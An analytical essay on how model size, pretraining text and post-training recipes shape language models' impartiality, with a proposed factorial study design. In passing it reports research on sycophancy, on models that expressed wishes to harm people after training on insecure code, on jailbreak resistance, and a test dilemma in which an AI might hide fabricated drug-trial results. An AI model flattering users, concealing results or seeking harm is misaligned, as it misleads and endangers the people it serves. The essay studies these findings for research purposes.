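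Together, the counted verbs still received only 10% to 16% of the probability, well below the 30% minimum that Laubrock set for comparing base and chat models. Some of the rest went to blanks and punctuation, and some to verbs missing from the lists. In a scenario about identity theft, the 14B model gave "report", which wasn't on the list, a probability of about 10%, more than any counted verb. In a scenario where a fourteen-year-old wants to get alcohol, the pro-social share was zero at every size, although the 14B model gave "not" a higher probability than "help".

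The experiment measures refusals of harmful requests, not impartiality. A model could refuse to write phishing emails and still favour one country's citizens over another's. The scenario closest to impartiality is a request for jokes about an ethnic group to tell at a company event. In that scenario, the pro-social share was zero up to 4B, then 0.82 at 8B and 0.88 at 14B. Even this result might reflect a rule about behaviour at work rather than equal concern for the group.

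### Chatbot text in the pretraining data

In most of the scenarios, "a user" makes a request of the model. A model trained on many chatbot conversations could complete such a prompt with "refuse" because chatbots usually do. Qwen's developer reported using earlier Qwen models to write some of the pretraining text for Qwen2, and adding instruction data to it. Qwen3's pretraining text may contain similar material, but it isn't public, so outsiders can't check this or confirm that all five sizes were trained on the same text.

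Even the label "base" needs checking. The model card for the newer Qwen3.5-9B-Base describes the model as pretrained only, but lists its training stage as pretraining and post-training.

Base models refuse some harmful requests. In 2024, researchers gave 100 harmful requests to Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B. The base models refused 48% of them on average, while their chat versions refused 90%. Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2 were trained after ChatGPT's answers had begun to spread across the web, but LLaMA 1, whose training text predates ChatGPT, also refused about half of the requests.

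Pythia 12B, another model trained on older text, refused only 13% of requests in a plain format that labelled the speakers "User" and "Assistant". When a sentence describing a helpful and polite assistant was added, it refused every request, often by claiming that it didn't understand or couldn't help. A model can therefore refuse requests without having been trained on chatbot text. Ordinary text contains many examples of people saying "Sorry, I can't help with that", and a reader would expect a polite assistant to refuse to help with a crime.

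Chatbot conversations in the pretraining text may still explain part of the Qwen3 trend. Even if they make up the same small share of the text for all five models, the larger models may imitate them better, just as a larger model may copy a teacher's answers more closely in fine-tuning.

Running the 28 scenarios on Pythia would show whether the trend appears without chatbot text to imitate. An easier check on Qwen3 would be to replace "a user asks me" with "a customer asks me" and describe the narrator as a shop assistant. If the pro-social share then stopped rising with size, imitation of chatbots would be the more likely explanation.

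### Knowing a norm and favouring it

A model can know a norm better without changing what it does by default. Law accepts this in the Cosmos Institute essay, which compares the model to an actor who can play a saint or a villain, but replies that such knowledge is what makes post-training work. That may be true, but Law still concedes that knowledge alone doesn't determine how a base model will respond.

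In the Qwen3 experiment, models showed knowledge of the norm at a smaller size than they showed a default in its favour. The experimenter added "As a moral person" or "As an immoral person" before "I would choose to" and compared the pro-social shares. The gap between the two characters was 0.04 at 0.6B, 0.50 at 1.7B and 0.81 at 14B. The 1.7B model could already tell the two characters apart, but without either description its answers were closer to the immoral character's. From 4B upwards, the models' answers without a description were closer to the moral character's.

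Measurements inside base models mostly concern what the models know. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether internal activity separated language about each of five moral foundations from other text. The activity did so for all five foundations in all seven base models, though any separation score above 0.55 counted as success, a low threshold given that chance is 0.5. The foundations include fairness and loyalty, and a model that represents both has the concepts it needs to argue either for treating strangers equally or for putting one's own group first.

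*Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* tests whether models endorse equal rights, using 8,094 statements that combine 38 human rights with 213 identities, such as women or poor people. The models had to judge statements such as "women have the right to equal pay" true or false, and "false" counted as an error. On average, four base models made errors on 11.97% of the statements and their chat versions on 9.85%.

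The team then used a method that needs no human labels. It tries out true and false labels for the statements and keeps a set in which the labels don't contradict each other and the model can easily predict each one from the rest. This reduced the error rate to 4.1%, so the base models had learned the principle of equal rights better than their direct answers suggested. Without the search, a user would get an error rate closer to 11.97%.

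Some of the errors may not be moral errors. The statement that poor people have the right to own property is a factual claim, and it is false in some places. When the researchers changed the wording to "should have the right", the error rate fell considerably.

The 70-billion-parameter Llama model made fewer errors than the 8-billion-parameter one, but Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model did about as well as the larger Llama. Two Llama sizes are too few to establish a trend. Even a perfect score would not show that a model weighs people's interests equally, because the test includes no cases where one person's interests compete with another's.

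### A false trend at 14 billion parameters

The way an experimenter reads the answers can also produce a size trend. In *Emulate or Estimate?*, Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) compared models' answers to economic survey questions with those of Americans. For Qwen3 base models from 0.6B to 14B, they read each answer from the probabilities the model assigned to the option letters. The 8B model matched the human answers best, while the 14B model's answers were about as far from them as a uniform distribution over the options.

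Grief-Albert and colleagues suggest that a stronger preference for certain positions in the list, rather than a loss of knowledge about public opinion, may have spoiled the largest model's answers, but they didn't establish the cause. Such a preference would be harder to notice in a study of impartiality, because if the options were four nationalities in shuffled order, a model that chose by position would pick each about equally often and look impartial.

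For their main experiment, the team dropped the option letters. The base model continued an interview in its own words, 100 times for each of 59 questions, and another language model matched the replies to the survey options. The 14B model's average error was now 0.457 steps along the answer scale, compared with 0.582 for equal probabilities. Its text reflected public opinion, which the team had missed when reading the first letter.

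Some free answers are unusable. The share was about 18% for the 14B model and, for the base versions of OLMo 3, 21% at 7 billion parameters and 13% at 32 billion. As with refusals, the missing answers could hide a preference, and their share can change with size. A trend is more convincing when it appears in both the option probabilities and the free answers.

The Qwen3 experiment on harmful requests also relied on next-token probabilities from the 14B base model. Position bias can't explain its result, since the prompts contained no list of options. Still, it would be worth letting the models finish their sentences, because "I would choose to help" might continue with "the police", which would not mean complying with the request.

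### Favouritism towards "us" across sizes

*Generative Language Models Exhibit Social Identity Biases*, the 2023 study that compared sentences beginning "We are" and "They are", also covers all eight Pythia models. The table gives its two odds ratios, where 1 means no difference between the groups.

| Pythia model | Ingroup solidarity | Outgroup hostility |
|---|---|---|
| 70M | 2.03 | 2.85 |
| 160M | 2.35 | 2.42 |
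| 410M | 1.88 | 1.79 |
| 1B | 2.40 | 1.98 |
| 1.4B | 1.94 | 1.85 |
| 2.8B | 2.17 | 1.83 |
| 6.9B | 1.96 | 2.10 |
| 12B | 1.97 | 2.17 |

Solidarity shows no trend. Hostility falls at first and then rises a little, but the margins of error are wide (1.72 to 2.73 for the 12B model), so the later rise may be noise. Among these models, which were all trained on the same text, a 170-fold increase in size did not lead to more even writing about "us" and "them".

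The researchers ran the same test on sentences from the Pile and found solidarity of 1.97, the same as in the 12B model. This fits Law's account of pretraining, in which models learn the norms of human text. But those norms include favouring one's own group, so there is no reason to expect a larger model that learned them more faithfully to become impartial. The Pile's hostility was only 1.43, lower than in any of the Pythia models, so the models don't simply reproduce their training text.

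When the researchers pooled ten model families, hostility rose very slightly with size. This result is less reliable than the Pythia figures because the pooled models were trained on different texts and some were instruction-tuned. The LLaMA models, several of which are large, also had unusually high ratios, which could account for much of the rise.

High ratios can be misleading too. LLaMA 13B scored 7.90 for hostility, nearly four times Pythia 12B's score, yet it generated far fewer negative sentences about "them" (141 in 1,000, compared with 269). Its ratio was high because it generated very few negative sentences about "us" (20 in 1,000, compared with 144). Studies of size trends should therefore report both rates as well as their ratio.

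The test measures the tone of sentences, not how a model weighs people's interests. "We are a group of talented young people" sounds like an advertisement, and a model can write it without ranking anyone below anyone else. To test for favouritism more directly, an experimenter could give a speaker a nationality and a choice to make. For example, a nurse from Kenya has one dose of medicine and two patients, one from Kenya and one from Peru. The prompt stops just before the nurse names the patient who will get the dose. The experimenter then repeats it with a nurse from Peru, listing the patients in both orders for each nurse.

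Suppose the log-odds of choosing the Kenyan patient are 1.2 with the Kenyan nurse and −0.4 with the Peruvian one. Then

favouritism towards compatriots = (1.2 + 0.4) / 2 = 0.8

general lean towards Kenya = (1.2 − 0.4) / 2 = 0.4

Favouritism and the general lean need separate trends. Favouritism may grow with size simply because larger models are better at predicting what a partial nurse would do. The general lean is closer to a failure of equal weighting, particularly if it remains when the prompt gives the nurse no nationality and asks whom it would be right to treat. It might also reflect how often each country's name occurs in the training text. Biderman and colleagues found that, about 45% of the way through training, accuracy began to depend on the frequency of relevant terms in models with at least 2.8 billion parameters, while this link was largely absent in smaller models. Because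 the Pile is public, an experimenter can count the country names in it and check whether the lean follows their frequency.

Testing whether a model weights patients from different countries equally also requires choices between unequal numbers of patients. A model that doesn't choose ten Kenyans over one Kenyan isn't doing the task, so its answers about Kenya and Peru should count as missing rather than impartial. Many of the smaller Pythia models may fail this check, which would leave fewer model sizes for measuring the trend.

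The repeated PolyPythias runs can help show how large a trend would have to be to distinguish it from chance differences between runs. If the general lean varied between runs of the same size with a standard deviation of 0.2, two single models would have to differ by about 0.55 for chance to be an unlikely explanation. A line fitted through all eight Pythia sizes could detect a smaller trend, of about 0.16 for each tenfold increase in size, or roughly four percentage points for a share near 50%. This assumes that large models vary between runs as much as small ones do, which can't be checked with the PolyPythias runs above 410 million parameters.

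## Crossing model size with post-training

To see how model size and post-training combine, a researcher has to vary both in the same experiment. Comparing base models of different sizes leaves out post-training, while a base model and its chat version are the same size. The simplest experiment starts with a small and a large base model, applies the same post-training to a copy of each, and asks all four models the same questions.

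Statisticians call this a factorial design. A good one needs more than two model sizes, because a straight line fits any two points perfectly. It also needs more than one model family, in case a trend is peculiar to Llama or Qwen, and several post-training runs per model with different random seeds.

### Four models and four coefficients

Let Y be the percentage of impartial answers, s the logarithm of model size, and p a marker that is 0 for base models and 1 for chat models. The design estimates

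Y = α + βs + γp + δsp

If s is 0 for the small model and 1 for a model ten times larger, the coefficients mean the following:

- α is the small base model's score.
- β is the effect of a tenfold increase in size on base models.
- γ is the effect of post-training on the small model.
- δ is the interaction, or how much more post-training adds to the large model's score than to the small one's.

Among chat models, the effect of size is β + δ. Here is an invented example:

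| | Base | Chat | Effect of post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 40% | 60% | +20 |
| Large | 45% | 80% | +35 |
| Effect of size | +5 | +20 | |

α is 40, β is 5, γ is 20 and δ is 15. A study of the chat models alone would find that size adds 20 points, but among base models it adds only 5. The other 15 points appear only when a model is both large and post-trained.

The score rises by 40 points from the small base model to the large chat model. There are two correct ways to calculate how much of this is due to scale, depending on which change we count first. If we count scale first, the score rises from 40 to 45 with the larger model and then to 80 with post-training, so scale accounts for 5 points, an eighth of the rise. If we count post-training first, the score rises from 40 to 60 with post-training and then to 80 with the larger model, so scale accounts for 20 points, half of the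 rise.

Averaging the two would credit scale with 12.5 points, but splitting the 15 points that need both changes this way is only a convention. Similarly, we can calculate how much a rectangle's area grows if its length doubles, but not what share of the area is due to length. Both orders give the same answer only when δ is zero.

The size of the interaction also depends on the unit. Suppose a tenfold increase in model size raises the share of impartial answers from 10% to 20% in base models and from 50% to 69% in chat models. In percentage points, size has nearly twice the effect on chat models. But the odds of an impartial answer rise by a factor of about 2.25 for both, so there is almost no interaction in log-odds. In the main example, size multiplies the odds by about 1.2 for base models and 2.7 for chat models, so the interaction remains in either unit. Researchers should report results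 in both units, particularly when some scores are close to 0% or 100%.

### What counts as the same recipe

To match post-training across model sizes, a researcher could give the models the same training data, train them for the same number of steps, or move them the same distance from their base models. Models trained on the same data for the same number of steps can still end up at different distances from their base models, because developers usually train larger models with a lower learning rate.

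*Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) describes one of the most complete open post-training recipes and applies it to the Llama 3.1 base models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. Each model went through SFT, DPO and then RL on tasks with checkable answers. The 8B and 70B models trained for two epochs on the same SFT data, but the 8B model's learning rate was 2.5 times as high. For DPO, the 8B model trained on 271,409 preference pairs. The 70B model's set added 82,783 pairs from extra WildChat prompts and left out 19,890 pairs about following precise instructions, for a total of 334,302.

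Lambert and colleagues chose these settings to get the best benchmark scores at each size, which makes sense for building useful models. In a study of neutrality, though, the extra WildChat pairs are a confound because real users' conversations may include contested questions.

They also ran SFT with several random seeds and kept the best run. The average benchmark score ranged from 59.8 to 60.1 across five runs of the 8B model, and from 70.0 to 72.6 across three runs of the 70B model. An impartiality study should keep every run, since the run that scores best on mathematics and coding may not be typical in how it answers moral questions.

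To match distance instead, a researcher can measure how far training has moved a model with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

distance = average of log[ π(answer) / π₀(answer) ]

Here π is the trained model's probability for an answer, π₀ is the base model's, and the average is over answers that the trained model writes. Bhatia and colleagues found that, even with the same data, PPO changed a model's stances more when the penalty for distance from the starting model was weaker. But a large model might need a smaller change to learn the same behaviour, and matching models on distance would then give it too much training.

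Matching the data across model sizes shows what would happen if a developer reused a dataset on a larger model, while matching the distance shows whether the same amount of change makes models of different sizes equally neutral. A practical compromise is to fix the data and the number of passes through it, and to choose the learning rate for each size based on performance on ordinary tasks. Saving checkpoints during training also lets the researcher compare the models at equal distances afterwards.

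### Experiments that cross size and training stage

In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues crossed model size with the amount of preference training in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, using models that are now far out of date.

Bhatia and colleagues trained four base models, Llama 3 with 3 and 8 billion parameters and Qwen3 with 4 and 8 billion, on each of two SFT datasets, WildChat and Alpaca. Models trained on WildChat were consistently more neutral than those trained on Alpaca, so γ depends heavily on the recipe. But the sizes within each family differ by less than a factor of three, which is too little to estimate β or δ.

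*Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025) came closer to a full design by testing base and chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B and 70B on political questions. Bias appeared to fall with size among the chat models, but the base models' scores are harder to use. The base models didn't answer "yes" or "no" to a plain question, so the test relied on prompts containing example answers. With these prompts, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B leaned towards "yes" on six of the seven target questions, while the base version of OLMo leaned strongly towards "no". If a base model's score mostly reflects a tendency to answer "yes", the estimates of β, γ and δ will all be wrong.

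The published Tülu 3 checkpoints let researchers cross model size with training stage without training anything. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) used them to trace the moral questions on which a model gives in to the user. The scores below compare the pattern at each earlier stage with the pattern in the finished model, and they behave like correlations. Each range covers four versions of the measure.

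| Compared with the finished model | Tülu 3 8B | Tülu 3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | −0.01 to 0.04 | −0.01 to 0.07 |
| After SFT | 0.35 to 0.59 | 0.46 to 0.74 |
| After DPO | 0.73 to 0.90 | 0.95 to 0.99 |
| Another developer's chat model from the same base | 0.01 to 0.21 | 0.11 to 0.44 |

At both sizes, the base model's pattern barely predicts the finished model's. Another post-training recipe on the same base also produced a largely different pattern. This suggests that post-training determines which moral questions a model gives in on, though Ren and colleagues' results for base models imply that some general tendency to agree with users comes from pretraining.

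The near-zero scores for base models may be partly due to noise, because erratic answers can't correlate strongly with anything. The last row doesn't isolate the effect of size, because the other chat model is Meta's own at 8B but Hermes 3 at 70B.

### Putting values into the pretraining text

Bhatia and colleagues studied only post-training. They left separating its effects from those of pretraining to future work and pointed to an early attempt, which has since grown into a full paper, *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026). In it, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues kept post-training the same and changed the pretraining text.

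They wrote a constitution, a list of values for an AI assistant to follow. A language model then used it to write short first-person reflections on about 10% of the pretraining documents, half of them harmful and half harmless by volume of text. One version used the reflections throughout pretraining, another used them only in its final phase, and a third used them both times. They also trained one model on the original text and another that did not learn from the harmful documents.

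They did all this at two scales, 1.7 billion parameters with 100 billion tokens and 3 billion parameters with 500 billion tokens. Every model then went through SFT on the same 300,000 conversations, whose answers expressed the same values as the reflections.

One test used dilemmas that the training had not targeted. In one, an AI discovers fabricated results in a trial of a life-saving drug and must report them or hide them so patients can still get the drug. The table shows how many percentage points better the models did when reflections appeared throughout pretraining rather than only at the end.

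| Test | Smaller scale | Larger scale |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding the risky choice in dilemmas | about 4 | 19 |
| Hard questions about the constitution | about 7 | 14 |

The timing of the reflections therefore mattered more at the larger scale. Adding them only at the end worked at least as well against jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals), and scale made little difference to that comparison.

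This is an interaction between scale and pretraining data, with post-training held fixed. But the experiment covers only two scales, which differ in both parameters and text (about ninefold in computation), and uses one random seed. The small 4-point gap may be noise. When an earlier version of *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* appeared as a blog post about the smaller models, a reader objected that the jailbreak results for early and late reflections did not differ significantly. The team agreed that some confidence intervals overlapped.

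The team also varied the post-training. When SFT used the datasets' original answers instead of answers that matched the reflections, the models with early reflections lost their advantage in the dilemmas. Raising the share of safety examples in SFT from 0% to 60% made models more resistant to jailbreaks but barely changed their choices in dilemmas.

Minder and colleagues conclude from the second result that pretraining determines value alignment. The first result contradicts the strong version of this claim, because early reflections helped in the dilemmas only when the SFT answers matched them. As in the invented example, the gain required both changes.

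They also say that post-training can't install values that a model didn't learn in pretraining. Their experiments don't establish this, because they used only SFT and didn't train directly on the dilemmas. DPO, which they didn't test, moved Bhatia and colleagues' 3-billion-parameter model towards whichever side of the immigration debate the preferred answers took, though it moved the model only part of the way when those answers opposed immigration. A defender of the claim could reply that the base model had already learned both positions from its training text, and that DPO only selected one.

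None of the tests measured equal weighting. The closest result came at the larger scale, where models with early reflections ranked truthfulness and justice highest among 16 values, while models without them ranked learning and creativity highest. The team read the models' choices from the probabilities of the options, because models often hedge or refuse when they write freely. The results therefore can't show whether early reflections also make neutral answers more common.

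### The character that post-training selects

If post-training only selects from what pretraining supplies, it may make little sense to ask which of the two a model's impartiality comes from. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that a base model learns to imitate many kinds of people and characters in order to predict text well, and that post-training then selects and refines one of them, the assistant. An impartial assistant might draw on the mediators, judges and reference librarians in the pretraining text. Its impartiality would then depend both on pretraining to supply these characters and on post-training to select them over others, such as patriots.

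The theory explains why models trained to write insecure code also began to express a wish to harm people. Marks and colleagues suggest that insecure code is evidence about what kind of character would write it, so training on it makes the assistant more like a malicious person. In the same way, training on a few thousand balanced answers about tax policy might make a model more like a mediator on every subject, including questions about whose lives to save.

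Internal measurements offer some support. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that patterns of internal activity corresponding to character traits are already present early in pretraining. Strengthening or weakening these patterns still changed the behaviour of the finished chat model. The study concludes that pretraining determines the persona and post-training only adjusts how strongly it is expressed.

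The word "only" goes too far. If post-training can turn a trait from barely noticeable to dominant, it has a large effect on users, even if the trait's internal pattern formed in pretraining. Marks and colleagues are more cautious, saying that some representations first form in post-training and that current tools may be better at finding those from pretraining. They are also unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour the theory explains.

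Both stages can also contribute to the same kind of bias. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) measured bias in OLMo 3 7B over the course of training. Total bias roughly doubled from pretraining to SFT, reaching 35.8%, then rose to 46.2% after DPO and 51.5% after RL. The bias that the study classes as deep stayed close to its level in the base model, and post-training mostly added shallow bias.

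### Values inherited by reward models

Pretraining can also affect the result through reward models, which score answers during some kinds of post-training. Developers usually build them from existing language models. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested whether a reward model keeps some of the values of the language model it was built from.

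In one study, ten popular reward models based on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma scored every token in their vocabularies as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Llama-based models gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success", and the Gemma-based models gave relatively high scores to words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends".

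The team tested whether different preference data had caused this by training new reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B with the same data and settings. The gap was widest at the start of training and narrowed during roughly the first third, but it never closed. Larger preference datasets reduced it, though it took about 100,000 pairs or more to bring the Llama and Gemma versions close together. Reward models based on Qwen still differed from both after 100,000 pairs.

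A standard formula for RL with a penalty for moving away from the starting model shows why this matters. If training reaches its ideal result, then for an impartial and a partial answer to the same question

log-odds after = log-odds before + λ × (reward for impartial − reward for partial)

where λ is larger when the penalty is weaker. Pretraining affects the starting log-odds, and it can also affect the rewards if the reward model has inherited values from its base.

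In the invented example, post-training raises the small model from 40% to 60%, multiplying the odds of an impartial answer by 2.25. With the same rewards and the same λ, the large model would rise from 45% to about 65%. The example puts it at 80%, and the other 15 points would need another explanation, such as a different reward model or training that came closer to its ideal result. If a developer builds a separate reward model from each base model, some of δ may come from values the reward models inherited from their base models. An experiment that includes this kind of RL should use the same reward model at every size.

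The evidence for inheritance from pretraining is good but incomplete. Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models starting from the chat versions of Llama and Gemma, so some of the inherited values could come from Meta's and Google's post-training. But they also found the same difference in the word probabilities of the two base models, which makes pretraining the more likely source. Llama's relative preference for "freedom" over Gemma's "love" mostly grew with model size, but they measured this only in chat models.

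The results are less informative about impartiality. Llama-based reward models ranked words about fairness higher than Gemma-based ones did as answers to what is greatest, while Gemma-based models ranked words about loyalty higher. But Gemma-based models also ranked loyalty words higher as answers to what is worst, so it's unclear whether they favour loyalty at all.

### Questions that still have answers

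The objection is right that there may be no fact about what share of a model's impartiality comes from pretraining. The interaction in the invented example already leads to that conclusion, whether or not the theory about characters is true. But a developer can still ask how changing one thing would affect the score, such as applying the same recipe to a model ten times larger, removing neutral answers from the SFT data, or leaving chatbot conversations out of the pretraining text.

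Researchers have already made such changes to pretraining. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes 6.9-billion-parameter models trained from scratch on text that differed only in its content about AI systems. Marks and colleagues report an experiment of this kind in which more descriptions of well-behaved AI led to better-behaved assistants after post-training, while more descriptions of badly behaved AI had the opposite effect. The same design would work for impartiality. One model's pretraining text could include many characters who refuse to rank lives by nationality, and another's could include just as many who put their compatriots first.

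Changing only one part of a recipe takes fewer resources. When Lambert and colleagues removed the safety data from Tülu 3's SFT mixture, the 8B model's average safety score fell from 93.1 to 74.7, but most of its other scores hardly changed. Removing WildChat reduced the overall average only from 60.1 to 58.9. So a researcher can probably remove or replace the neutral examples in a recipe without making the model much worse at other tasks.

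Lambert and colleagues also show why size and pretraining text need separate tests. After the same SFT, Llama 3.1 8B scored 31.5 on a set of difficult mathematics problems and Llama 3.1 70B scored 53.7. Qwen 2.5 7B scored 49.4, and Qwen 2.5 Math 7B, a model of the same size with extra mathematics in its pretraining, scored 56.4. Size made the bigger difference here, but the added mathematics text also raised the score. Text about moral questions could likewise change how impartial a model is without any change in size.

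### A study that could separate the explanations

A pilot needs no training, because the models already exist. Lambert and colleagues released all three Tülu 3 sizes after each stage of post-training (SFT, DPO and RL), and Meta released the base models, which makes 12 models. Asking them all about whose lives to save would give a first estimate of β, γ and δ for one model family and one post-training recipe. It would also show which questions the base models can answer.

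The full study could use five Pythia base models from 410 million to 12 billion parameters and the five Qwen3 base models from 0.6 to 14 billion. The Qwen3 models are more capable, but their training text may contain chatbot conversations, while Pythia's predates ChatGPT. If only the Qwen3 models become more impartial with size, chatbot text is one possible reason.

Each base model would go through three SFT recipes. All three would include the same 50,000 ordinary requests, such as summarising a letter or fixing a spreadsheet. People would write the answers, since answers written by a chatbot could pass on its neutrality.

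- The ordinary recipe adds nothing else, so it contains no examples of neutrality.
- The balanced recipe adds 2,000 moral and political questions, with answers that weigh lives equally or treat both sides alike.
- The one-sided recipe adds the same 2,000 questions, with answers that always favour one side. Half the runs favour one side and half the other, so that the results don't depend on which side it is.

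With six seeds for each recipe, this makes 180 fine-tuned models. Every size would use the same data and number of passes, and the researcher would choose the learning rates using ordinary requests before looking at any impartiality scores.

The main measure would be how often a model gives equal weight to people in different countries. Each of 1,000 scenarios would name two countries and ask whether to save ten people from one or ten from the other, with "No preference" as a third option. Two more questions would set twenty people from one country against ten from the other, with each country having the larger group once. A model would pass a scenario if it chose "No preference" when the numbers were equal and the larger group both times when they weren't. A model that answered at random would pass only about 4% of scenarios, so random answers wouldn't make it look impartial. The prompts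 should state who dies and rotate the order of the options.

Models that can't reliably choose saving twenty people over ten from the same country shouldn't be included in the trend. The researcher should also test even-handedness with open-ended answers to political questions, counting refusals separately, and impartial beneficence with ordinary and reversed statements. Each of these measures should have its own trend, because a post-training recipe could improve one and not the others.

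The number of seeds matters less than one might expect. Suppose that repeating the pretraining of one model would change its score by a standard deviation τ, and repeating its post-training would change it by a standard deviation ω. With k post-training seeds per size, the standard error of the size trend among chat models is

√[ (τ² + ω²/k) / Σ(s − s̄)² ]

where s̄ is the average of s. For the five Qwen3 sizes, the sum in the denominator is about 1.18. If τ and ω are both 3 percentage points, the standard error is 3.9 points with one seed, 3.0 with six and 2.8 with sixty. Extra seeds soon stop helping because every chat model of a given size starts from the same base model, and they can't average out that model's peculiarities.

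A trend has to be about twice its standard error to be distinguishable from chance, which here means roughly 6 points for each tenfold increase in size. The 5-point effect in the invented example would be too small to detect in Qwen3 alone, but averaging the trends from both families lowers the threshold to about 4 points.

These figures leave out the smaller error from the choice of scenarios, and real noise could be much larger. When Itzhak and colleagues fine-tuned a T5 model three times on the same data with different seeds, its negativity bias scores were −0.34, 0.21 and −0.45. The pilot has only one run per size, so it can't measure this variation. The researcher should first run several seeds on one small model and then recalculate the sample size.

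Each explanation of impartial answers predicts a different set of trends with size:

| Explanation | Base models | Ordinary recipe | Balanced recipe | One-sided recipe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More pretraining makes models impartial | Rises | Rises | Rises | Rises |
| Post-training examples make models impartial | Low and flat | Low and flat | High and flat | Low and flat |
| Larger models copy their examples more closely | Flat | Flat | Rises | Falls |
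| Post-training selects an impartial assistant that larger models have learned better | Flat | Rises | Rises | Rises less, or falls |

The ordinary recipe is the best test of the theory about characters, because it teaches a model to be an assistant without showing it how an assistant answers contested questions. If impartiality increases after this recipe, the model must have learned it elsewhere. An increase in Qwen3 but not in Pythia would suggest that Qwen3 had learned how chatbots answer, though the families differ in other ways. An increase in both would suggest that older human writing already links helpfulness with impartiality.

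The one-sided recipe tests whether the effect of size depends on what developers teach. If impartiality scores rise with size after the balanced recipe but fall after the one-sided one, larger models are better at learning whichever attitude their examples show. A developer who wanted a partisan model would then get a more partisan one by making it larger.
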